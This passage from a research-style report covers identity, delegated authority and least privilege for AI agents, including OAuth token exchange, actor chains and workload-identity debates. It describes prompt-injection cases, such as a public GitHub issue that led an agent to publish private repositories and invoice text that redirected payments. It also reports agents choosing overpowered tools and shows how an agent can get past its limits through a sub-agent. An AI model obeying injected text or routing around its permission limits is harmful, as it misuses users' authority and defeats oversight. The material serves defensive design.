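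*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a similar reported attack on GitHub. A malicious instruction in a public repository, where anyone could post text, led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent was using its user's access token rather than a service account, but the attack also relied on excess permission. With such a broad token, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools.

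Trying to recognise hostile text is a weak defence on its own. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways. He puts more trust in safeguards outside the model that limit what the agent can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a supplier may submit an invoice but may not edit the company's records, so an agent reading that invoice should not be able to edit them either.

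Followed strictly, the rule would also stop the accounts agent from queuing the payment, because suppliers can't do that either. The company would have to divide the work. The agent could extract the total and the order number from the invoice, and an ordinary program could compare them with the order and queue the payment to the bank account already on record. Maria would still get her invoice checked, but the agent would do less of the work.

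### Permissions for a task nobody has set yet

A service account's standing permissions have to cover everything the software might need for any task. The nightly copying program needs the same short list of permissions every night. An agent that takes requests in ordinary language may need to read one document in the morning and edit twenty in the afternoon, so its account has to hold the permissions for both tasks during each one.

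Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a tool for managing software projects, that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else. Nobody could have written this policy before hearing the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different policy. But its context now contains text from the issue, which a stranger may have written. If the system derives the new permissions from that context, the stranger could influence them. Clearing the context first is safer but discards what the agent has learned.

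Even for a known task, choosing the right tools is only part of applying least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which least privilege has to apply. The last column below applies each level to Maria's request.

| Level | What to limit | The invoice check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the model can see | Document store, purchase orders and payment queue |
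| Invocation | Use of a tool at the current step | No payment queue until the comparison is complete |
| Argument | The object, recipient or amount | Invoice 4471 and its order, no others |
| Data | How much a tool returns to the model | Totals and order lines, without bank details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that reads the scan cannot queue payments |

A service account typically settles the first level and perhaps part of the third. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) therefore treats every tool the model can see as authority the agent always holds, even when the current step doesn't need it.

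An alternative is to give an agent few permissions at first and have it ask a person to approve each extra one. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that people will keep reading the requests. They cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who approves that many is probably not examining each one. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves to the permissions they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

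They propose giving an agent a small set of permissions and letting it borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions would use up more of it. They have not yet tested how well this works. An existing system called Progent checks each tool call against a written policy, and Christodorescu and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of attacks in benchmark tests, for example from 41.2% to 2.2%. But the right policy still has to be written for each task, and if a language model writes it, the problem of hostile text returns.

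### When several programs share a key

If the reporting tool in the invoice example still runs under the same account as the agent, the log entry for the altered supplier record could refer to either. Google Cloud notes that its audit logs show which service account made a change but not which application was using the account. The log also gives no reliable way to tell who used a service account key. An investigator who finds the entry would have to consider the agent, the reporting tool and every developer who ever downloaded the key.

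Sharing the account also makes the agent harder to stop. Disabling the account at 10:50 also stops the reporting tool, so an administrator may hesitate to do it. If she replaces the key instead, she has to find every program that uses it before those programs start to fail.

Giving each agent its own account is an easy fix for much of this, and service-account guidance already recommended single-purpose accounts. But a separate account identifies only the software, not the person using it. When an application serves many users through one service account, Google Cloud's logs record the account's access but not which user prompted it, so the company has to write its own log entries to connect the two. Recording the agent's model and version, as in South's enhanced service account, would not identify Maria either.

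### Is the difference only one of degree?

An experienced administrator may object that these problems are not unique to agents. Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records without containing a language model. Ordinary software crashes, behaves differently under load, contains faults that its reviewers missed, and holds far more permissions than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are ordinary automated scripts, had excessive privileges. They also cite a vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. Google Cloud's advice assumes that developers are often unsure which permissions a new application needs. The administrator may conclude that companies able to manage with scripts like these can also manage with agents.

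The figures show that excess permission is an old problem, and an organisation that blames agents for it will overlook its scripts. But a script's unused permissions do little harm until someone exploits a fault in its code, whereas an attacker may be able to make an agent misuse its permissions just by placing a sentence in text it reads.

The two also differ in whether a fault can be reliably repaired once someone finds it. SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, was once a very common weakness. David C describes how developers got rid of most of it with queries that keep the command separate from the data, so the database doesn't run the data as a command. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, because a language model makes no such separation internally. He may be wrong, since researchers are still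 working on the problem. For now, a company that discovers an injection in its accounts agent can make another one less likely or less harmful, but it cannot eliminate the fault by correcting a line of code. So although unpredictability is a matter of degree, the lack of a dependable repair seems to be a real difference.

The objection is stronger for agents that do very little. Suppose the model only reads an invoice and returns a total. Ordinary code then checks that the total is a number, compares it with the order and passes any mismatch to Maria. A reviewer can list everything this software might do. An invoice written to mislead the model can produce a wrong total but cannot add a step to the process. This system hardly counts as an agent, since the model chooses no actions. The controls for scripts suit it well as long as its tests include wrong totals.

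Some designs bring more capable agents closer to this. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure plan-then-execute designs, describes agents that write a plan and then carry it out, with access at each step only to the tools that step needs. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss stricter versions, including one called CaMeL, which derive the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. For Maria, the plan would be to fetch the invoice, fetch the order, compare them and queue the payment if they match. The agent would read the invoice only after the plan was set, so text hidden in the invoice couldn't add a step to change the bank details.

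A malicious invoice can still affect the values that pass through a fixed plan. If the payment step takes its bank account number from the invoice, the attacker can redirect the payment without adding a step. A fixed plan also makes the agent less flexible. When the invoice refers to two orders instead of one, an ordinary agent might look up the second, while an agent with a fixed plan has to stop or ask. And if the model writes a new plan for every request, no reviewer has approved it, so something has to check it before it runs.

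Whether script controls are enough therefore depends on how much the model can still choose once the program is running. David C suggests judging the stakes by imagining an attacker using the agent's tools directly. With the program that returns a total, the attacker could submit a false number and trigger a comparison with the order. With the agent on the old reporting account, the attacker could redirect the company's payments, and no review of the agent's code would have prevented it.

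## How does an agent carry authority delegated by someone else?

The log entry for the fraudulent invoice named a service account, but neither Maria nor the agent. A separate account for the agent would have put its name in the log. To record Maria's name as well, the systems an agent calls need evidence of whose authority it is using. They can't rely on the agent's own statement, because the model's output may follow whatever text it has just read. In 2020 engineers standardised a way to issue credentials that carry both names, mainly for ordinary web services that call one another.

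### Two log entries for one action

Suppose the accounts agent reads invoice 4471 at 10:42 on Maria's behalf. Depending on how the agent connects, the document store records one of these lines:

```
Impersonation:  10:42  user=maria  read invoice-4471  allowed
Delegation:     10:42  user=maria  actor=accounts-agent  read invoice-4471  allowed
```

Impersonation can be narrow. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes impersonation with a limited scope, a time limit or even a single use, so an impersonating agent might hold a credential that opens one invoice and expires a minute later. That could well be safer than a properly delegated agent with access to everything. But the document store still can't tell the agent from Maria, so it can't let her delete an invoice while refusing the same request from the agent. An administrator who wants to block the agent from the store may have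 to lock Maria out too. And if Maria says she never opened invoice 4471, the log entry can't show whether she or the agent did.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth 2.0 is the framework that lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without knowing her airline password. An authorisation server checks that she agrees and gives the app a token, which the app presents to the booking system. Jones's standard, usually known as RFC 8693, adds a way to trade existing tokens for new ones. Companies use it for "on-behalf-of" access, which could work like this for Maria's request:

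1. Maria signs in, and the agent's application receives a token that represents her, called the subject token.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the company's systems and receives a token for itself, called the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for permission to read invoices in the document store.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can include a field, "may_act", that identifies who is allowed to.
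5. The server issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the document store.

The new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "exp": 1791370020,
  "scope": "invoice:read",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
}
```

Here "sub" names the user whose authority the agent is using, and "act" names the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the system that should accept the token, the expiry time (in seconds since the start of 1970) and the permission. The server normally signs the token, so the store can detect whether anyone has altered it.

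A company can use RFC 8693 and still end up with impersonation. If the agent sends only the subject token, delegation is impossible under the standard, and the new token represents only Maria. Even when the agent also sends an actor token identifying itself, the authorisation server's policy determines whether the new token names both Maria and the agent. A buyer would therefore learn more from looking at a decoded token than from a vendor's claim to support the standard.

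If an agent asks for "read" and "pay" at both the document store and the payment queue in a single request, it is asking for both permissions in both places. It can avoid this by making a separate request for each service. The server should also authenticate whoever asks for a token exchange, because otherwise a thief could exchange one stolen token for others.

### When an agent hires another agent

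Suppose the accounts agent passes the scanned invoice to a sub-agent that reads images. The sub-agent can exchange the token it received for one of its own, and the server can record the history by putting one "act" field inside another:

```json
"sub": "maria",
"act": {
  "sub": "scan-reader",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
}
```

The outermost "act" field identifies the current actor, and nested "act" fields identify earlier ones. Jones says that a system deciding whether to allow access must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and that earlier actors are "informational only".

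This rule can let an agent get around its own limits by going through a sub-agent. For example, a company might bar the accounts agent from payroll files but allow Maria to open them, along with the scan reader, which also works for the payroll department. If the accounts agent asks the scan reader for a payroll file, the payroll system checks only Maria's and the scan reader's permissions and allows the request. An investigator could later find the accounts agent's part in the nested field, but the payroll system could not use that field to refuse the request. If the company wants the accounts agent's limits to apply to the scan reader too, the new token has to exclude access to payroll files.

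South describes two ways of narrowing permissions at each step. The agent can ask the authorisation server for a token with fewer permissions, which keeps control in one place and makes withdrawal simpler but adds a delay. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets anyone holding a token make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but if Maria withdraws her permission, it may not be possible to notify every sub-agent holding a copy immediately. South suggests limiting such credentials to a fixed number of operations to reduce the damage from a late withdrawal.

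The history may also be incomplete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking a chain across several exchanges. It proposes six variants, which differ partly in how much of the chain each participant discloses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that different kinds of token are also inconsistent in how they represent a delegated actor and whether they identify it as an agent, a person or some other type. Both texts are still Internet-Drafts, so a company whose agents call agents at other firms can't yet assume that the chain will arrive intact.

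### What an outsider can verify

Inside one company, the document store can trust the company's own authorisation server, but an outside service has less evidence to rely on when an agent claims to represent Maria. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given the agent the permissions it needs.

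Their proposal uses a separate token for each part of the claim:

| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The user's login provider | Who the user is, as in an everyday login |
| Agent-ID token | The system that registers the agent | An identifier, and possibly the agent's capabilities and known limits |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | References to the other two tokens, the permissions granted, and an expiry time or a place to check for withdrawal |

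The outside service checks the signatures and checks that the delegation token refers to this user and this agent. It then compares the request with the permissions. In the RFC 8693 example, the authorisation server confirms the delegation, but here Maria signs it herself. Her signature is stronger evidence that she made the grant, although it can't show that she read it carefully.

The agent's token can also list what the agent can't do, so that others know its limits. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent handles only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's credential had listed this limit, the portal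 could have requested that a person review the video.

The design has drawbacks. An agent that uses many services may need a separate sign-in for each, and the login provider learns which services the agent uses. South and colleagues suggest that another format, verifiable credentials, would reveal less to a central provider, but companies have less experience with it and fewer ready-made tools for it. The design also depends on the outside service enforcing the limits it reads.

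### Whose limits apply?

Once a system knows both the user and the agent, it still needs a rule for combining their permissions. One common policy takes the overlap:

effective authority = agent's ceiling ∩ delegator's permissions ∩ task grant

The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if every set contains it. The agent's ceiling is the most the organisation ever lets this agent do. The delegator's permissions are what the user can do herself, and the task grant is what she has allowed for this task. RFC 8693 doesn't require this policy, though its tokens can carry some of the information the policy needs.

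For payment limits, the overlap is simply the smallest number. Suppose the company caps the accounts agent at £1,000 per payment. Maria, as a clerk, may approve up to £500. She asks the agent to pay a particular invoice and allows up to £200. The agent can then pay min(£1,000, £500, £200) = £200. Other arrangements give quite different results:

| How the agent gets its authority | Limits the payment system applies | Largest single payment |
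|---|---|---|
| Delegation with a task grant | £1,000, £500 and £200 | £200 |
| Delegation without a task grant | £1,000 and £500 | £500 |
| Service account with the agent's ceiling | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Director's borrowed session | The director's £50,000 | £50,000 |

If the agent uses the service account, Maria can have it make a payment twice as large as any she could approve herself, because the payment system no longer checks her limit. Using the director's session is worse, because the payment system treats the agent's requests as the director's own and doesn't apply the agent's £1,000 ceiling.

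The same rule applies to kinds of action. Maria may be allowed to edit supplier records, but the agent doesn't need that permission to pay one invoice, so her task grant can leave it out. Hidden text in the invoice may still lead the model to select the editing tool, but the supplier system would refuse the call. A limit on each payment doesn't prevent a long series of £200 payments, so the total needs a separate cap.

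### A vendor's test of the overlap

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) reports a test of what happens when the user's limit no longer applies. Okta sells identity software for agents and helped write the method that performed better, so the test also serves as advertising, but it does include the decoded tokens.

The company set up a finance server with permissions to read one's own salary, read everyone's salary, and change anyone's pay. Charlie, an engineer, was allowed to read only his own. Alice, who plans compensation, could read everyone's, and Bob, who runs finance, could do all three. An agent acting for each of them first requested permission to read that person's own salary, then added a request to read everyone's, and finally added one to change pay.

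When Okta registered the agent as an ordinary service application, the server granted all nine requests. Charlie's agent received a token that let it read the chief executive's salary and change anyone's pay, and Alice's agent could also change pay. With a separate agent identity and Okta's preferred exchange, the server refused the three requests that exceeded Charlie's or Alice's entitlements and granted the other six. It rejected each excessive request in full, so when Charlie's agent asked for access to his own salary and everyone else's together, it did not get a token even for his own.

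The service application also used an RFC 8693 exchange, and its tokens named Charlie in the "sub" field, so the salary server could identify whom the agent was working for. But only the application's permissions determined whether the token was issued. A correct name in a token does not limit access unless that person's permissions are also checked. Okta attributes the difference to the agent's identity. A company might also be able to prevent the excess access by adding the missing check to the older exchange, which the test did not try. The mistake is easy to miss because each token looks valid, though we can't infer from one vendor's configuration how often companies make it.

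Okta's version of the overlap permits only what the agent, the user and the resource all allow. It has no task grant. That makes no difference to Charlie, whose own permissions are narrow, but Bob is allowed to change everyone's pay. If Bob asks only to see his own salary and the agent reads a hostile document while doing the task, the agent can request and receive permission to change pay. His case matches the £500 row of the invoice table, except that the limit is the whole payroll.

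### When the overlap is the wrong rule

A customer asks an online shop's agent to refund a damaged kettle. If the agent could use only the permissions it shares with the customer, it could never issue a refund, because she has no permission to take money out of the shop's account. Her request prompts the refund, but the authority to pay it comes from the shop, which wants the agent to issue refunds.

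A scheduled agent that pays approved invoices at two in the morning has no user present. The administrator who set the schedule may have had no authority to make payments, or may have left the company. Kasselman and colleagues distinguish an agent acting for a user from one acting for a system or on its own behalf. In the last case, the agent gets its token differently, by authenticating as itself. "On its own behalf" describes how the agent logs in and doesn't imply that it has interests or bears responsibility. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) treats a scheduled workflow as acting for an identified organisation under that organisation's rules, which seems to describe the source of the authority better.

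For these agents, the organisation takes the delegator's place in the formula. The refund agent's authority might be the overlap between its ceiling and a refund policy that allows it to return no more than the customer paid, for an order from the past 30 days, and only to the original card. The shop still has to check that the customer placed the order, but her own access rights don't limit the payment.

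The refund agent is the kind of deputy Hardy worried about, because it spends the shop's money on the basis of text from a stranger. Ordinary code should check the amount, the date and the card. If the model decides whether the policy applies, a persuasive message may be enough to get a refund on a kettle the customer never bought.

The refund agent and the accounts agent on a service account each do something that the person asking could not do. But the shop has decided to offer refunds to customers and has set the conditions, while nobody at Maria's company decided that clerks should be able to make £1,000 payments. An organisation that exempts an agent from the overlap should be able to identify such a decision and who made it.

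One agent may also switch between the two arrangements. The accounts agent might pay Maria's invoice on her authority during the day and send the company's scheduled payments at night. Its log therefore has to record whose authority it used for each action.

### Several people, long jobs and old systems

The formula assumes one delegator, but teams increasingly share agents. South gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a group chat. She is allowed to see salary data, but others in the chat are not. If the agent uses her permissions, it can disclose salaries to the whole group while following its access rules exactly.

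A safe rule would let the agent use only information that everyone in the chat may see. This is very restrictive, because adding an intern to the chat reduces what the agent can tell the finance chief. The agent could send sensitive answers privately instead. Actions need a different rule. If Maria asks for a payment in the chat, her own limit should apply, whoever else is reading. According to South, no widely used protocol supports shared agents of this kind, so each company has to build its own arrangement.

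A long job can also outlast the token that authorizes it. Ordering equipment and opening accounts for a new employee may take an agent several weeks, while a token tied to a manager's login may last an hour. A token that lasts for weeks would avoid interruptions, but it would also keep working if the manager changed jobs on the third day.

RFC 8693 describes each token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. Cancelling the manager's token therefore won't necessarily cancel the agent's, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. It is safer to give the agent a lasting identity but require it to request a new, short-lived token for each step, with the manager's current permissions checked each time. An attacker who takes over the lasting identity can also keep requesting tokens, so South wants organisations to be able to remove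 that identity from every connected system at once.

Some steps will exceed the original grant. In South's example, a signing bonus above the normal limit needs someone's approval while the rest of the work continues. The authorisation server can send a request to that person's phone, which she can answer without being logged in to the agent. Kasselman and colleagues add that the approval has to produce a grant from the authorisation server. Clicking "approve" in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the agent could mishandle a confirmation that exists only inside it.

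Many older systems support none of this and accept only a password or fixed key. South proposes a gateway, a program between the agent and the old system that checks the agent's token, applies the limits, and then logs in with the old password. The old system still records only the shared account, so the company has to keep the gateway's log, which names Maria and the agent, and be able to match its entries to those in the old system. The arrangement fails if the agent can get the password and bypass the gateway.

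A gateway doesn't help much with agents that operate a browser as a person would. These agents click through the same pages as the user, often within her logged-in session, and the website can hardly distinguish the agent from the user. In such cases the agent is impersonating its user, even if the company classifies it as something else.

### Permitted access for the wrong purpose

Even a perfect delegation can't ensure that the agent uses its authority correctly, and this matters more than any of these complications. Suppose Maria lets the agent pay one invoice of up to £200, and the agent pays £190 to the wrong supplier. The token is genuine, Maria delegated the authority, and the amount is within every limit, so the payment system has no basis for rejecting the payment. The log will correctly show that the agent acted for Maria.

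The same can happen without any payment. An agent with permission to read customers' addresses for invoice reminders can also use them for a marketing campaign nobody requested, or copy them into a reply to an attacker. The read request is identical in each case, and access control normally has no information about why an actor makes it. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, all executives of the payment-technology company ChainIT, start from the problem that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside the purpose it was given.

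One response is to put the purpose in the credential. In South and colleagues' design, the delegation token can include a summary of the agent's goal, and a user can have separate credentials for work and private life. A service could then refuse to let a work assistant fill in a private form. But a field reading "purpose: check paper supplier's invoice" has no effect unless the service can compare it with each request. If a language model makes that comparison, an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

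South and colleagues therefore want to translate purposes into permissions that ordinary software can enforce. In their example, a user allows an agent to read and write files about a project but not the financial folders. A language model turns this instruction into a formal list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user corrects and approves before it takes effect. The agent then can't open the financial folders even if it is deceived.

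The translation is the weak point because the model may interpret "sensitive data" differently from the user, and the user can overlook an error in a long list. The list may also become outdated as the company adds folders. Kasselman and colleagues call an agent's task its "Mission" and expect a planning step to turn it into access requests, but they treat the method as out of scope for their draft. South's similar idea, in which a user approves a broad intention such as booking travel and the system works out the permissions, also lacks a method for doing so.

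Payments are easier, because a payment has only a few details that matter. Several proposals tie an approval to exactly those details:

- Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass between services. Such a token can include the amount, and a service that receives it can't reuse it for a larger payment.
- Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, has the user sign a record of her instruction and then another of the specific purchase. If she has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the second record itself, provided that the purchase meets her conditions exactly.
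- Blackburn and colleagues calculate a digest, a short code derived from the payer, payee, amount, destination and other details. Any material change produces a different digest, so the earlier approval no longer fits. The credential for making the payment works only once.

Blackburn and colleagues also let an agent make payments without asking if the purpose, payee and amount are within set limits, and require a person's approval in other cases, such as when the payee is new. This would reduce the number of prompts that people approve without reading. The protocol is their own company's, and the case for it so far rests on its design.

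With any of these methods, Maria can be confident that the payment she approved is the one that goes through, but the payment itself may still be wrong. If hidden text has already led the agent to put the attacker's bank account in the payment request, the digest will protect the wrong account number. The company still needs the separate check against its own supplier records.

Of the limits Blackburn and colleagues list, software can check the payee and amount directly, but it can check the purpose only as far as someone has expressed it through details like these. "Pay the paper supplier for order 882" is easy to check this way because the order identifies the supplier and the price. "Use these addresses only for reminders" is hard to check because the misuse happens after the agent has read the addresses, and the token that allowed the reading has no control over the text once it is in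 the model's context. To protect such information, the company has to restrict what reaches the model, for instance by masking personal details first, as South suggests, or where the agent can send its output. A reminder agent could pass a customer number to an ordinary mailing program and never see the address.

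## Is an agent's identity closer to a workload's or to a person's?

A token that names Maria and the accounts agent is of little use unless the company can tell that the software presenting it is the accounts agent. Companies already know how to identify running software by checking which program it is and where it runs. They also know how to identify people by having them log in, after which those people can delegate some of their authority to others. Engineers working on agents disagree about which of these practices to build on, and some want a separate category for agents.

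### The agent as a workload

The Internet-Draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the most detailed case for the workload view. Its six authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other identity and security companies. They define an agent as a workload, so they propose to identify it the way companies already identify other workloads. For the accounts agent, this would go roughly as follows:

1. The company gives the agent a single identifier, made up of the company's domain and a path such as finance/accounts-agent.
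2. When the agent starts, a provisioning system gathers evidence about it, such as which software is running and on what machine. Engineers often call this check attestation.
3. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the system issues a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key.
4. The agent uses the key to prove its identity to the document store.
5. Before the credential expires, the system repeats the check and issues a new one.

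Every credential must have an expiry time, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend a short one. A thief who steals a ten-minute credential at a random moment has an average of five minutes to use it, compared with 45 days for a fixed key that the company replaces every 90 days. To get a new credential, the thief would have to pass the check in step 5.

In a June 2026 review, Yaron Sheffer, who works on other drafts in the same group, asked for the rule that the language model must never see these credentials, and the July version includes it. Bu (2026), replying to the review on the group's mailing list, suggests that the component holding the credentials should also be able to refuse the model's requests. This is needed because hiding credentials from the model protects them from theft, but the model can still misuse them. In the fraudulent invoice example, it could change a supplier's bank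 details without seeing any credential.

Jeff Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft, thinks the industry has nearly all the standards it needs but lacks a guide to fitting them together. In *Assembly Required*, he points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let software log in to their platforms with workload credentials instead of fixed keys. This is good evidence that the method works for connecting a program to a platform. It is weaker evidence that the method works for an agent that goes on to act for Maria, since logging in doesn't show whose authority the agent is using.

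The workload identity working group, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The draft's status page, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists it as replaced by the group's own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The proposal is now a starting point for the group rather than a standard, and the group can still rewrite any of it.

### Are all agents workloads?

Not everyone in the group accepted the premise. According to notes from a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which hosts the group, one participant asked whether the draft could separate agents from workloads. Another withheld his support because he thought the draft conflated definitions. A third said she didn't believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether software with only a client name and a secret would count as one. Most of the other speakers supported the work, though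 some had helped write it.

The question is hard partly because "workload" is a broad term. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as "software executing for a specific purpose", possibly with several running instances. That covers both an AI agent and a program that copies invoices every night, so the label alone doesn't help an administrator much.

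It is more useful to ask whether the company can carry out the checks. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the notes of an earlier meeting, records Justin Richer, one of the group's chairs, asking what it means for an agent to "look like a workload". Sheffer partly answers this in his review. He thinks the model suits software that an organisation builds, runs and inspects itself, but suits agents bought or rented from other companies much less well.

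Suppose Maria's company rents the accounts agent from a vendor, and the agent runs on the vendor's machines. The company can still name the agent and limit its permissions, but it may be unable to check what software is running. If the vendor changes the model, the agent's name will stay the same. The company then has to trust what the vendor tells it about the software, and the credential is only as reliable as that information.

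### The agent as a consultant

Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, argued the opposite in *Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads*, a February 2026 post on his blog, Unmitigated Risk. He starts with a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, which takes a bolt from Bin A and puts it in Hole B. If the arm reaches for Bin Z, the system shuts it down, because its task doesn't involve that bin. Hurst thinks workload identity suits software that, like the arm, follows routes an engineer has planned.

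Hurst instead compares agents to Alice, a consultant whom a chief executive hires to "fix efficiency". Her badge identifies her as acting for the chief executive. When the problem leads her to the basement, a guard checks the badge and lets her in, although nobody had listed the basement in advance. The badge doesn't open every door, because the guard also applies company policy. Like Alice, agents use someone else's authority and find their route as they go, so Hurst places them in a similar position in an identity system, without claiming that they are people.

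Hurst thinks the openness of the environment matters more than the unpredictability of the agent. He imagines asking an agent to find out why a company can no longer issue certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. The agent might go from public logs to a supplier's status page, then to a chat channel, a three-year-old wiki page and someone's personal notes. An administrator who could have listed those five places beforehand would already have solved much of the problem.

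Hurst concedes that most agents today don't work like this. They do narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or resolving a support ticket, for which he considers workload identity "a reasonable fit". His argument is about longer, more open-ended work, where he expects most of the value to lie. The accounts agent only reads an invoice and compares it with an order, so by his account workload identity is a reasonable fit for it too.

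An agent that finds unexpected routes through a company's systems looks a lot like an intruder doing the same. Hurst accepts this, and says that only delegated authority, an enforced policy and a log of each step separate the two. So he doesn't want agents to be free to go anywhere that isn't explicitly forbidden. A consultant's contract typically sets a scope of work, puts some things off limits, such as personnel records, and requires approval before she commits more than $50,000. Similar terms might let the accounts agent look up anything about the paper supplier's orders, but keep it out of payroll and require Maria's approval before it writes to the supplier. Hurst knows of no deployed identity protocol that supports this combination of terms, although some policy languages can express it.

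The comparison between an agent and a person is weakest at the basement door. The guard can let Alice in partly because she understands what the chief executive wants and would face consequences for abusing the badge. Hurst writes that agents have "neither liability nor common sense", and they may follow an instruction literally in a way its author would have stopped. The guard therefore has much less to rely on when an agent presents the same badge. Hurst concludes that the surrounding systems have to supply the missing restraint. That seems right, but it also means that a person's identity is a poor guide to how far anyone should trust an agent.

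### A category of its own

If agents resemble workloads in some ways and people in others, a company could give them their own category. Kalyanasundaram's position paper on "first-class identity principals" proposes this, and directory products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID provide one. A directory is a company's central record of its users and accounts. With a separate category, an administrator can list every agent, require an owner for each, and apply a rule such as "no agent may change a supplier's bank details" to all of them.

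The separate category for agents mostly adds new records to existing identity systems. Kalyanasundaram would extend current standards, and Hurst notes that Entra Agent ID uses the familiar on-behalf-of access. An agent with its own type of directory entry can still have far too much access or act without anyone's authority.

Hurst does think agents need some mechanisms that neither workloads nor people have. One is trust that grows during a task and returns to zero at the end. Another is a single proof of which software is running and who authorised it. A service can already check these separately, but he says nobody has worked out how to combine them into one object that an outsider can verify. He also wants better isolation between sessions, because hostile text saved in an agent's memory can affect a later task. A company could adopt any of these without changing how it classifies agents.

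South's paper for the OpenID Foundation describes four models of agent identity rather than choosing between people and programs. The last column applies each model to the accounts agent.

| Model | What the identity rests on | The accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced service account | The company's record of the software, with details such as its model and version | Has its own entry, whoever makes the request |
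| Delegated user sub-identity | A user's session | Exists as an extension of Maria's login |
| Federated trust | An agreement between organisations to accept one another's identities | Can identify itself to the paper supplier's system |
| Portable identity | Credentials that stay with the agent when it moves | Keeps its identity when the company changes platform |

The enhanced service account is close to the workload position, while the sub-identity is derived from the user's identity. Federated trust and portable identity concern where an identity can be used, so a company can combine them with other models. For example, it might register the accounts agent as an enhanced service account and agree with the paper supplier that the supplier's system will accept that account. A sub-identity is harder to combine with portability, because an identity that depends on Maria's session ends when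 the session does.

A company choosing among these models can't yet rely on an answer from NIST, whose February 2026 concept paper left the question open.

### How much of the dispute is real?

When the accounts agent asks for invoice 4471, the document store must verify that the request comes from the approved software running where it should, which is the purpose of attestation. It must also verify that Maria authorised the request, which no inspection of the software can show.

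Both sides want attestation and delegation, and their proposals largely describe different layers of the same system. Kasselman and colleagues say that a user must delegate authority to an agent that acts for her, and that services must consider her identifier when deciding on access. Hurst calls attestation a prerequisite, because nobody can safely delegate authority to software that might have been tampered with. He wants delegation and consent built on top of it.

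Hurst still objects to starting from the workload side. He says that everything one has to add, such as delegation and consent, comes from systems designed for people, so the result is human identity "with extra steps". He may well be right about where the ideas came from, but Maria's company has to install the same two checks either way.

His account of workload identity is also more rigid than the one Kasselman and colleagues published in July, five months after his post. He describes trust relationships that engineers fix before the software runs. Under the July text, an agent can look up which authorisation server protects an unfamiliar service, and a server can obtain information about an agent that nobody registered beforehand. The text also allows for a person's approval partway through a task, and requires services to stop honouring access once they receive notice that someone has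 withdrawn it. These provisions make the workload model usable in more open environments, although they don't determine what an agent should be allowed to access.

Sheffer found the draft unclear about when workload identity is enough and when an agent also needs OAuth, the framework for delegated access. He sensibly suggests using workload identity alone for calls that stay within one organisation and involve no delegation, and adding OAuth when a service must check whose authority the agent is using. An agent that checks nightly whether the company's document store is working would need only its workload credential. To open an invoice for Maria, it would also need to show the store that she had delegated access.

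### Can anyone list the permissions in advance?

The remaining disagreement is about permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step, which has to come before the agent asks for authorisation. Hurst objects that an agent on an open-ended task discovers what it needs only after it has started. Lombardo describes the same behaviour, writing that an agent "decides at inference time which tools to call", meaning while the model is running. So the two sides agree about what agents do but disagree about whether existing methods can handle it.

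The length of the task makes a large difference. Suppose that each step has a 2% chance of needing a permission that nobody listed, and that the steps are independent. The list then covers a task of *n* steps with probability

0.98ⁿ.

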